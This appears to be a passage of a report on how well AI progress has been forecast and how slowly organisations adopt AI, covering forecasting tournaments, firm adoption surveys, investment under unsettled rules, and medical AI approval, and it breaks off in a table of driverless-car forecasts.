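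AI still fails at most open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by the autumn AI systems had solved ten of the 49 unsolved problems in a FrontierMath collection, half of them with human help. Difficulty did not determine which problems they solved. They solved six of the 22 that the collection rates only moderately interesting and one of its three potential breakthroughs.

The error's implications for AGI are less clear. The 2023 edition of the researchers' survey put HLMI in 2047 and the solution of a Millennium problem in about 2050. Those dates are consistent, because a machine as good as the best mathematicians might still need years to solve such a problem. But the solution came first, and machines still cannot do every task better than people. The researchers were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive as well as the speed, so subtracting 28 years from their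 HLMI date would make little sense.

### Tournaments and surveys

Todd reviewed a period in which progress was speeding up, which makes slow forecasts look especially bad. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a longer record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

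Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
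| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the specialists expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. So their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general habit of doubting new technology.

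Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that even it beat that rule. This gives some support to the modellers' habit of extrapolating, at least over two or three years.

People who follow AI closely have forecast test scores more accurately. In the voluntary 2025 exercise whose participants expected human-level AI by 2030, 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. For a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 62% and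 the best model scored 82%.

Researchers' persistent underestimates of AI progress date mostly from the past few years. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall expectations "just right".

### How AI 2027 compares with events

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its dated predictions for test scores, company revenue and computing power with what had happened by the end of 2025. It expressed each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, so a change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six counted as 50%. The overall pace across the different kinds of prediction was about 65%. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

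In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion. The revenue gap later widened. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

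Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, and the result depended on choices they had to make. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, or 84% with a median. They thought those figures less informative and led with the lower category average, which counts in their favour. The time horizon was harder to grade. METR's measurements were at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph their group had published, which contained an error.

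### Company leaders' dated claims

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records prominent public predictions about AI and grades them against dated evidence. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven. It counted one as correct, a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. These are the four misses:

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline |
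|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" | September 2025 |

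Musk's claim failed on any reasonable reading, but whether Hinton's failed depends on the test. He predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists, and concluded that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger judged his forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It plainly hadn't, since their number in America grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But that test measures deployment rather than the capability Hinton forecast, and AI could outperform radiologists at reading scans for years before any hospital employed fewer of them.

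Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. At his own company, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code in 2026, so his forecast was too early but not absurd. Across the economy, it was far off. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, only about a fifth of respondents said their organisations were rolling out coding agents at scale.

The same survey suggests that Altman's forecast was early. Of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 27% reported scaling up AI agents in 2025 and 40% in 2026, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Some agents had therefore joined the workforce by his deadline, but whether they had "materially" changed what companies produced is a matter of opinion. Altman had said only that this "may" happen, so the forecast could not have been proved wrong even if it hadn't.

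Five verdicts are too few to calculate a success rate, particularly since the Ledger deliberately picks the most prominent predictions. Leaders have also been right. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in the month Altman had named, although OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern. The deadline for Amodei's most important dated forecast, powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, is still a few months away.

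### What a short record can say about distant dates

The AI forecasts that have resolved so far are less independent than they look. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI outcomes, all of which happened. If the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raised all four results. If that shared cause fully determined the outcomes, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest of the probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters were still badly wrong, but all four errors may have come from the same mistake.

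Forecasting questions also tend to cover areas where AI is improving quickly. People who write them need a number that will have changed by the deadline and that nobody can dispute, so they choose automatically scored tests on which AI is already improving. Companies train their models on similar problems. Few forecasters have to predict how well AI will calm an angry client or manage a building site, and slow progress on such tasks would not show up in forecasters' scores.

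Past forecasting errors give a reason to move a distant AGI date earlier, but they don't show by how much. LEAP's experts expected to wait 24 years for AGI. The wait researchers predicted for a Millennium problem was more than 16 times too long, and the same correction would bring AGI to 2027. Todd's predicted wait for FrontierMath was about four times too long, which would put AGI in 2032. If the LEAP experts' predicted wait is only twice the actual one, AGI would arrive in 2038.

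Accuracy over a few years also doesn't show whom to trust about the next few decades. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between short-run accuracy and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025's questions as those who expected it later. It also points out that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil expected similar progress on tests at the time, but their dates for full automation were decades apart. Their dates differed because they disagreed about what high scores would mean for real work, so no test result could have shown which of them was right.

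Forecasts that assume no slowdown are also hard to check. If a government imposes one, nobody will ever learn whether SAR would otherwise have arrived in 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet clear whether they are as good at conditional questions like this one.

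The results also depend on how the forecasts were chosen. The tournament's organisers fixed their questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, whereas the forecasts discussed in Todd and the Ledger were chosen after some of the results were in. Todd reports his own failures candidly, but a reviewer who wanted to show that AI was overhyped could have written only about Musk's and Altman's forecasts and the predictions about radiologists.

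### Revenue, output and jobs

The 421 participants in the 2025 exercise also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, even though they expected it to transform the world within a few years. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting value, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one they would have forecast only about $19 billion.

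Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They predicted 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and in October 2026 he judged that this had held. The figures since then are mostly consistent with that. American GDP grew at a fast annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but Axios reported in November that the latest upward revision came partly from investment in building AI. Data centre spending adds to GDP even if no one's work becomes more productive. Output per hour is a better sign of AI's use, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it had grown only 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of its growth over the past two years.

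AI's effect on employment is less clear. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in America than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause. But white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, well before AI agents could do much office work, so something else must explain at least the start of the decline.

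Forecasters can make large errors about AI companies' revenue and still be correct about the economy, because the economy is so much larger. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July is about a third of 1% of America's GDP of roughly $30 trillion, and some of it comes from abroad. Their revenue could double again and still be hard to find in the national statistics.

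## Why organisations adopt slowly, and what unsettled rules add

AI's effects are hard to find in national statistics partly because most organisations still work much as they did before. The law is not the main obstacle for many of them. An accounting firm can use AI to sort invoices or draft letters without anyone's permission, yet few firms have reorganised their work around AI. Anyone who wants to know how much delay regulation causes first needs to estimate how long adoption would take without it.

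### Four stages from method to ordinary use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms or laws. Each stage has a limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause a sudden change in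 the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, states that "deployment is not diffusion". It uses "deployment" to mean releasing a capability in a product, which can take a day. The deployment date in this report is closer to what the guide calls diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

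That example also shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the product began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply without users having to learn anything. Other obstacles are harder to remove by redesigning a product because they lie in the organisation that uses it.

One reason organisations adopt slowly is that mistakes can be harmful. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A hospital that has had this experience will test the next tool slowly, whatever its regulator requires. Self-driving cars similarly took more than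 two decades because developers could put them in harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic.

Another obstacle is that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. An AI system may have to work at a firm to learn how that firm handles difficult clients, and what it learns may be of little use elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up a step that was not causing the delay. A contract drafted in a minute may still wait a week for the other side's lawyers, who can now use AI to propose more changes.

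Slow adoption could delay some capabilities as well as their deployment, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress will come from repeated exchange between research and real-world use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence mostly inside its own laboratory. The past year's results in mathematics did not require such exchange, but developing an AI that manages building sites probably would.

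### Electric motors in factories

The essay's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and for nearly 40 years afterwards electricity had little visible effect on productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of production instead of along a shaft. To do that, they had to redesign the building, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so factories in many industries had to experiment.

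Buteau summarises David's figures in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920. Industries that installed more of the smaller motors tended to see a larger acceleration in productivity during the 1920s.

AI should spread faster than electricity did, for at least two reasons. AI can reach any office with an internet connection, whereas factories had to wait for power lines, and their owners had little reason to abandon a sound building before it wore out. More recent technologies have also paid off sooner. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), the productivity gains from information technology came faster and were larger than the early gains from steam. Electrification therefore supports the claim that reorganisation takes time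 more strongly than it supports a 40-year estimate for AI.

### Whether AI could install itself

The strongest reason to expect a short lag is that a sufficiently capable AI might redesign an office itself, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could read the firm's files, interview the staff, write the code that connects old systems to new ones, and train people to use the result. If it could do a whole job remotely, a manager might add it to a team much as she would a new employee, without reorganising anything.

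New firms could also push established ones to adopt AI faster. A start-up has no existing routine to replace, so it can build its work around AI from the first day. An established firm that would otherwise take ten years to change may have only three if such a competitor begins to take its customers.

In the blog post *AI is not normal technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but does not think this means AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. On the narrower question of whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong.

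Software development gives some idea of how much the lag can vary between organisations with access to similar tools. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while few of the organisations in McKinsey's survey were rolling out coding agents at scale. Anthropic has expert staff, work that is mostly text and code, and a strong reason to use its own product, a combination few other employers have. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their work, so people were still doing much of the installation.

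AI that could install itself would shorten technical work the most. It would do less to reduce delays caused by quarterly board meetings, union disputes, or managers who cannot agree who is responsible when the system makes a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that, a view that METR's assessment of Anthropic makes harder to maintain. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which recent AI forecasters have put in doubt. Their argument about adoption does not depend on these predictions about capability. They acknowledged a limit to that argument in May 2026, writing that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to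 change. The long lag therefore applies to jobs and output, but not to crime.

### How many firms use AI

Official surveys appear to disagree widely about how far AI has spread, mainly because they count different things.

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| American firms using AI in at least one business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
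| American workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| EU firms with at least ten staff using AI, 2025 | 20% |
| Euro area firms reporting any use of AI, 2025 | About 70% |
| Euro area firms reporting significant use, 2025 | 7% |

The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the U.S. Census Bureau's regular business survey. The second is higher because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% use it. Most adopters (57%) use AI in three or fewer business functions. The figure for workers comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some workers presumably use AI on their own initiative in firms that would not describe themselves as users.

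Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports the EU figure, which comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The last two figures come from a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries, described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Seventy per cent and 20% of European firms cannot both be using AI in the same sense. The lower figure for significant use matters most for a deployment date, although firms decided for themselves what "significant" meant.

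Adoption is rising quickly from a low base. In the EU it rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. In America it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 (Allen). The Census Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. With the new question, the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

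American firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was about the same. The following winter, 22% expected to be using it within six months. By early May the rate had not passed 20%, though the six months had not yet ended for some firms. Neither result suggests that firms were adopting AI much faster than they planned.

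These figures allow a rough estimate of when significant use of AI might become common. Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest near the halfway point and slowly again at the end. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. That ratio grew about 1.7-fold a year for AI in the EU between 2023 and 2025, and about 1.15-fold a year for electric power in American factories between 1899 and 1920. If significant use of AI starts from 7% of firms in 2025, it would reach half of them in about 2030 at the recent EU pace, or in about 2044 at the pace of factory electrification.

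The earlier date is probably too early, because starting to use AI is easier than using it heavily. The later date makes no allowance for the advantages software has over wiring. Both dates describe the spread of AI in general, but a capability that first exists in 2028 would begin spreading only then, though firms that had already reorganised around weaker systems would have less left to do.

### What economists expect once AI is capable

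Economists have to make an assumption about this lag when they forecast growth. The survey by Karger and colleagues (National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046) ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took about eight hours to complete. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, and some of them did not meet the criteria for inclusion. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

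Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

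The table gives each group's median forecast for annual American economic growth, first with everything considered and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
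| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2025–29 reveal little about the deployment lag, because in the rapid scenario AI may not reach its full abilities until the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative, because AI would have surpassed people at most tasks at least 14 years earlier. Economists still expect it to raise growth by only one percentage point in that period. Their forecasts imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion overall, a difference of 25%. The economists expect either that firms will still be adopting AI two decades after it arrives or that even firms that have adopted it will make modest gains.

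The economists' written explanations favour the first reading. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Since the economists reasoned from much the same history as Narayanan and Kapoor, their forecasts add less independent support than the number of respondents suggests.

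The economists were also very unsure. For 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the median economist's 10th percentile was 1% growth and the 90th was 7%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, more than of how fast AI will improve. Knowing when that capability will arrive would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

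### How an undecided rule makes waiting worthwhile

Regulation can add to this ordinary delay by requiring a step that takes time, such as the approval of a medical device. Firms may also put off investing while legislators are still settling a rule, even if the final version would have allowed the project.

Ben Bernanke analysed the second effect in a 1983 paper, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. When a firm cannot recover the money it spends on a project, investing now means giving up the chance to decide later with better information. That chance has value, so the project must be good enough to make up for losing it.

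Suppose a bank could spend 100 on rebuilding its loan department around AI. The project would return 180 under permissive rules and 40 under strict ones. Legislators will choose between them in a year, and the bank thinks both outcomes are equally likely. The bank discounts future money at 10% a year, so it divides next year's amounts by 1.1.

| Choice | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | (180 + 40) ÷ 2 − 100 | 10 |
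| Wait a year and invest only if the rules are permissive | ½ × (180 − 100) ÷ 1.1 | 36 |
| The same, if a rival's head start cuts the later return to 110 | ½ × (110 − 100) ÷ 1.1 | 4.5 |

Investing now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth more than three times as much because the bank avoids the loss it would make under strict rules. It therefore waits unless a rival is likely to take its customers in the meantime. With these numbers, the bank invests immediately if delay would cut the return below 122.

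Now suppose legislators had already passed a compromise under which the project would certainly return 110, the average of 180 and 40. The bank would invest immediately, because it would learn nothing by waiting. The year's delay is therefore due to the uncertainty alone. But settling the rule does not always lead to earlier investment, because the bank would never invest if legislators had already chosen the strict version.

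The effect is large even when the bank is optimistic. If it had to decide now or never, it would invest as long as it thought permissive rules were at least 43% likely. When it can wait a year, it invests now only if it thinks they are at least about 89% likely. The bank also waits longer when legislators delay. If it faced no threat from rivals and the project stayed equally good, it would rather wait up to 14 years for legislators to decide than invest today.

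Competition could shorten the wait in some industries but not in others. An AI company that delays adoption for a year may lose its market, whereas a water utility has no competitors. Even close competitors may all wait if they face the same undecided rule and can see each other holding back.

The bank would also do better to start now if it could recover at least 93 of the 100 under strict rules. A firm can cancel an AI subscription at the end of the month, but it cannot easily rehire a department it has dismissed or undo a new computer system. Unsettled rules should therefore delay deep reorganisation much more than casual use. That fits the European Central Bank's finding that 70% of firms use AI but only 7% use it significantly, though a shortage of skilled staff would produce the same pattern.

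### What firms report and what economists have measured

*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI council of the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports Eurostat survey results for 2025 from EU firms that had considered using AI but had not gone ahead. Lack of expertise was the most common reason, cited by 70.31%, while 53.61% cited legal uncertainty. Only 17.79% thought AI would not be useful. Euronews (2026), covering the same survey, also lists data privacy among the main barriers.

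Firms could give more than one reason, and the overlap limits what clearer law could achieve. About 70% lacked expertise, so at most about 30% cited legal uncertainty without also lacking expertise. If a firm without expertise cannot use AI whatever the law says, settling every legal question would allow no more than about 30% of the firms to start using it. At least 24% gave both reasons and would need both problems solved.

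The answers also leave out firms that never considered AI and firms that adopted it despite legal doubts. "Legal uncertainty" is an easy box to tick, and it may be a more comfortable explanation than a lack of money or interest. According to AI World, the question concerned uncertainty about legal consequences, which could mean who is liable under existing law if an AI system causes harm. That differs somewhat from the question Bernanke studied. Waiting for new legislation does not settle who is liable under existing law. A court may have to decide, and it can do so only after a firm has adopted AI and been sued.

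Comparisons between countries suggest that the law is far from the only reason firms adopt AI slowly. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 16.4% of Italian firms, although the same EU legislation applied to both. National laws and their enforcement differ, but so do workforce skills and firm size. AI World notes that the gap in adoption between large and small EU firms widened from 24 to 38 percentage points in two years.

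Studies of other kinds of investment have measured what firms do instead of asking them for reasons. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index of policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles that discuss it. In 2016 they reported that when the index rises, firms in sectors that depend heavily on policy such as defence, health care and finance invest less and employ fewer people. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion used the same index that year and found that investment fell most at firms whose spending was hardest to reverse, as the theory predicts.

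Recessions make policy less certain and also reduce investment, so they may explain part of the link between the two. The difference between firms is stronger evidence that uncertainty itself delays investment, because a recession alone would not obviously hit irreversible projects hardest. But these studies mostly concern buildings and equipment, and they can't be used to estimate how many months uncertainty adds to the deployment lag for AI. Measuring that would require comparing similar firms before and after legislators settled a particular rule, or firms in two places where only one had settled it.

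The theory implies that easing rules to speed up adoption could delay it at first, because a firm that expects lighter rules next year has a reason to wait for them. The EU is trying to simplify its rules on AI and data protection, partly to make its companies more competitive. That reform could slow investment until legislators finish it.

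## How approval rules delay particular uses

Even after legislators settle a rule, a firm may have to wait for permission under it. The process usually has five steps. The regulator or the maker classifies the use by how much harm it could do, and the maker gathers evidence that the system is safe and works. A reviewer examines the evidence and often asks for more. Permission may come with conditions, such as a limit on who can use the system. Finally, the maker monitors the system in use, and the regulator can withdraw permission if something goes wrong.

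Some of this work can begin before the capability date. While a product is still in development, a company can ask a regulator what evidence to provide, but it can't test the system until the system exists.

### From classification to certificate

Classification affects the length of the process most, because it decides whether a product needs the later steps. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Companies can usually sell low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, without applying to the FDA. Makers of moderate-risk devices, which include most stand-alone medical software, must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or use the separate De Novo route if there is none. Implants and life-sustaining devices need premarket approval, which typically requires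 clinical studies. AI that schedules patients or writes up a doctor's notes rarely counts as a medical device, so it usually needs no FDA approval.

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports figures from a 2024 industry survey. The first three rows show large companies' median times for a review of a device's technical documents.

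| Phase | Diagnostic tests | Other medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the review to start | 4.6 months | 6 months |
| Review | 8.3 months | 13.7 months |
| Issuing the certificate after a positive recommendation | 4.9 months | About 4 months |
| Average total in the survey | 17–19 months | 19–22 months |

Much of the time passes before the review starts or after it ends. For diagnostic tests, these two administrative phases come to 9.5 months out of 17.8, although medians do not strictly add up. Notified bodies could therefore become much faster without asking for less evidence. An EU regulation that applies from February 2027 sets a maximum time for each phase.

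The survey relied on manufacturers who volunteered, and they have a reason to complain about delays. It also reported only medians and averages, so it doesn't show how much the time varies between products, which a company planning a launch also needs to know. From 2028, notified bodies will have to publish their median times and how often they meet the limits.

A delay of 20 months does more harm to an AI product than to a heart valve. If the time horizons of the best models kept doubling every four months, new models would handle tasks 32 times as long by the time the certificate arrived. The maker cannot simply install a newer model, because in America a software change that significantly affects a device's clinical performance has traditionally required a new application. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot that would have assessed a developer's general practices instead of every product, but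 ended it in 2022 because it lacked the legal authority. Its guidance of December 2024 lets makers of AI devices get planned changes approved in advance. This helps with improvements that a company can describe beforehand, but probably less with replacing the whole model.

A certificate also does not guarantee sales. Many European hospitals will not buy a device until their health system has agreed to pay for its use. That decision can require different evidence, because a notified body checks whether the device is safe and performs as claimed, while the bodies that advise on payment ask whether it is better than what patients already get.

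### The first product of its kind

The best evidence on how unclear criteria slow a review comes from Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014), which covers American medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first device in a new category spent 34% longer in the approval process than the next company's device, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for the companies that went first.

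Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with approval times, which suggests that the delay doesn't come mainly from reviewers needing longer to understand a new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators. When the FDA put some modified versions into a new category from 1998, they faced a delay, even though the agency had first approved implantable defibrillators in 1983.

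The delay came mostly from uncertainty about what an application should contain. In 2002, companies first applied to sell drug-eluting stents, which hold an artery open and release a drug. According to MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015), the FDA did not publish its criteria for them until 2008, after five applications and four approvals. After it issued such guidance for nine types of device, approval times for later products fell by an average of 6.1 months, or 41%. They fell by 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents and 2.8 months for heart valves.

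Reviewers had usually handled several applications before they wrote the guidance, so their growing experience may explain part of the improvement. The evidence from defibrillators suggests that experience with a technology is not enough alone. A firm applying in a new category still has to find out which tests the regulator will accept.

Stern estimated that going first costs about $6.7 million per device, around 7% of the cost of developing one. Small companies seem to avoid that cost by letting others go first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers. Approval times therefore understate the delay, because they leave out products that small companies decided not to submit.

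The 7.2 months cannot simply be added to a forecast for medical AI, because Stern studied premarket approval. The FDA says this route accounts for only about 1% of device applications, and most AI software takes one of the lighter routes. Her explanation for the delay probably applies to medical AI better than the figure does. No regulator has long experience of judging an AI that examines a patient and chooses the treatment, so the first company to apply will have to help work out the criteria. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which uses Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear requirements, found that lack of knowledge can keep medical software companies, especially start-ups, out of the European market.

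### Utah's staged permission for AI prescriptions

Regulators can also allow a product into use early and collect some of the evidence while it is in use. In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

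Utah did this by suspending some of its own rules for one company, Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a term of twelve months, starting when the service opens to customers. Federal law still applies, as does any state law that the agreement does not expressly waive. Nolla may not offer anything outside its agreed proposal, suggest that the state endorses its product, or use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

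The pilot's pace depends on how many patients sign up. Nolla needs almost ten new patients a week to pass 500 within a year. With five a week, the pilot would still be in the second stage when the agreement ended, and would need an extension to reach the third. In the first stage a doctor still makes each decision, so the state's permission in October marks the start of a trial, not the deployment date.

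The first 500 patients can reveal common mistakes but are too few to rule out rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that it will make none with the first 100 patients. Even 500 patients without a serious error would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for acne creams, but for a drug that can kill, a regulator might want the rate to be below one in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 patients without an error, which means 58 years at ten patients a week or seven months at 1,000 a week. A large company can therefore move through the same stages far faster than a start-up, if the regulator lets it treat that many people while the risk is still uncertain.

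Utah has begun similar experiments with other kinds of care. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists new pilots for renewing prescriptions and planning pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) calls the programme controversial and notes that the pilots could eventually provide care without human review. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. If the evaluators publish good results, other states will have evidence to work from, but each must still change or suspend its own rules.

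### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer record of dated forecasts than AI doctors do, and companies have tried to launch them under very different laws.

| Company and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
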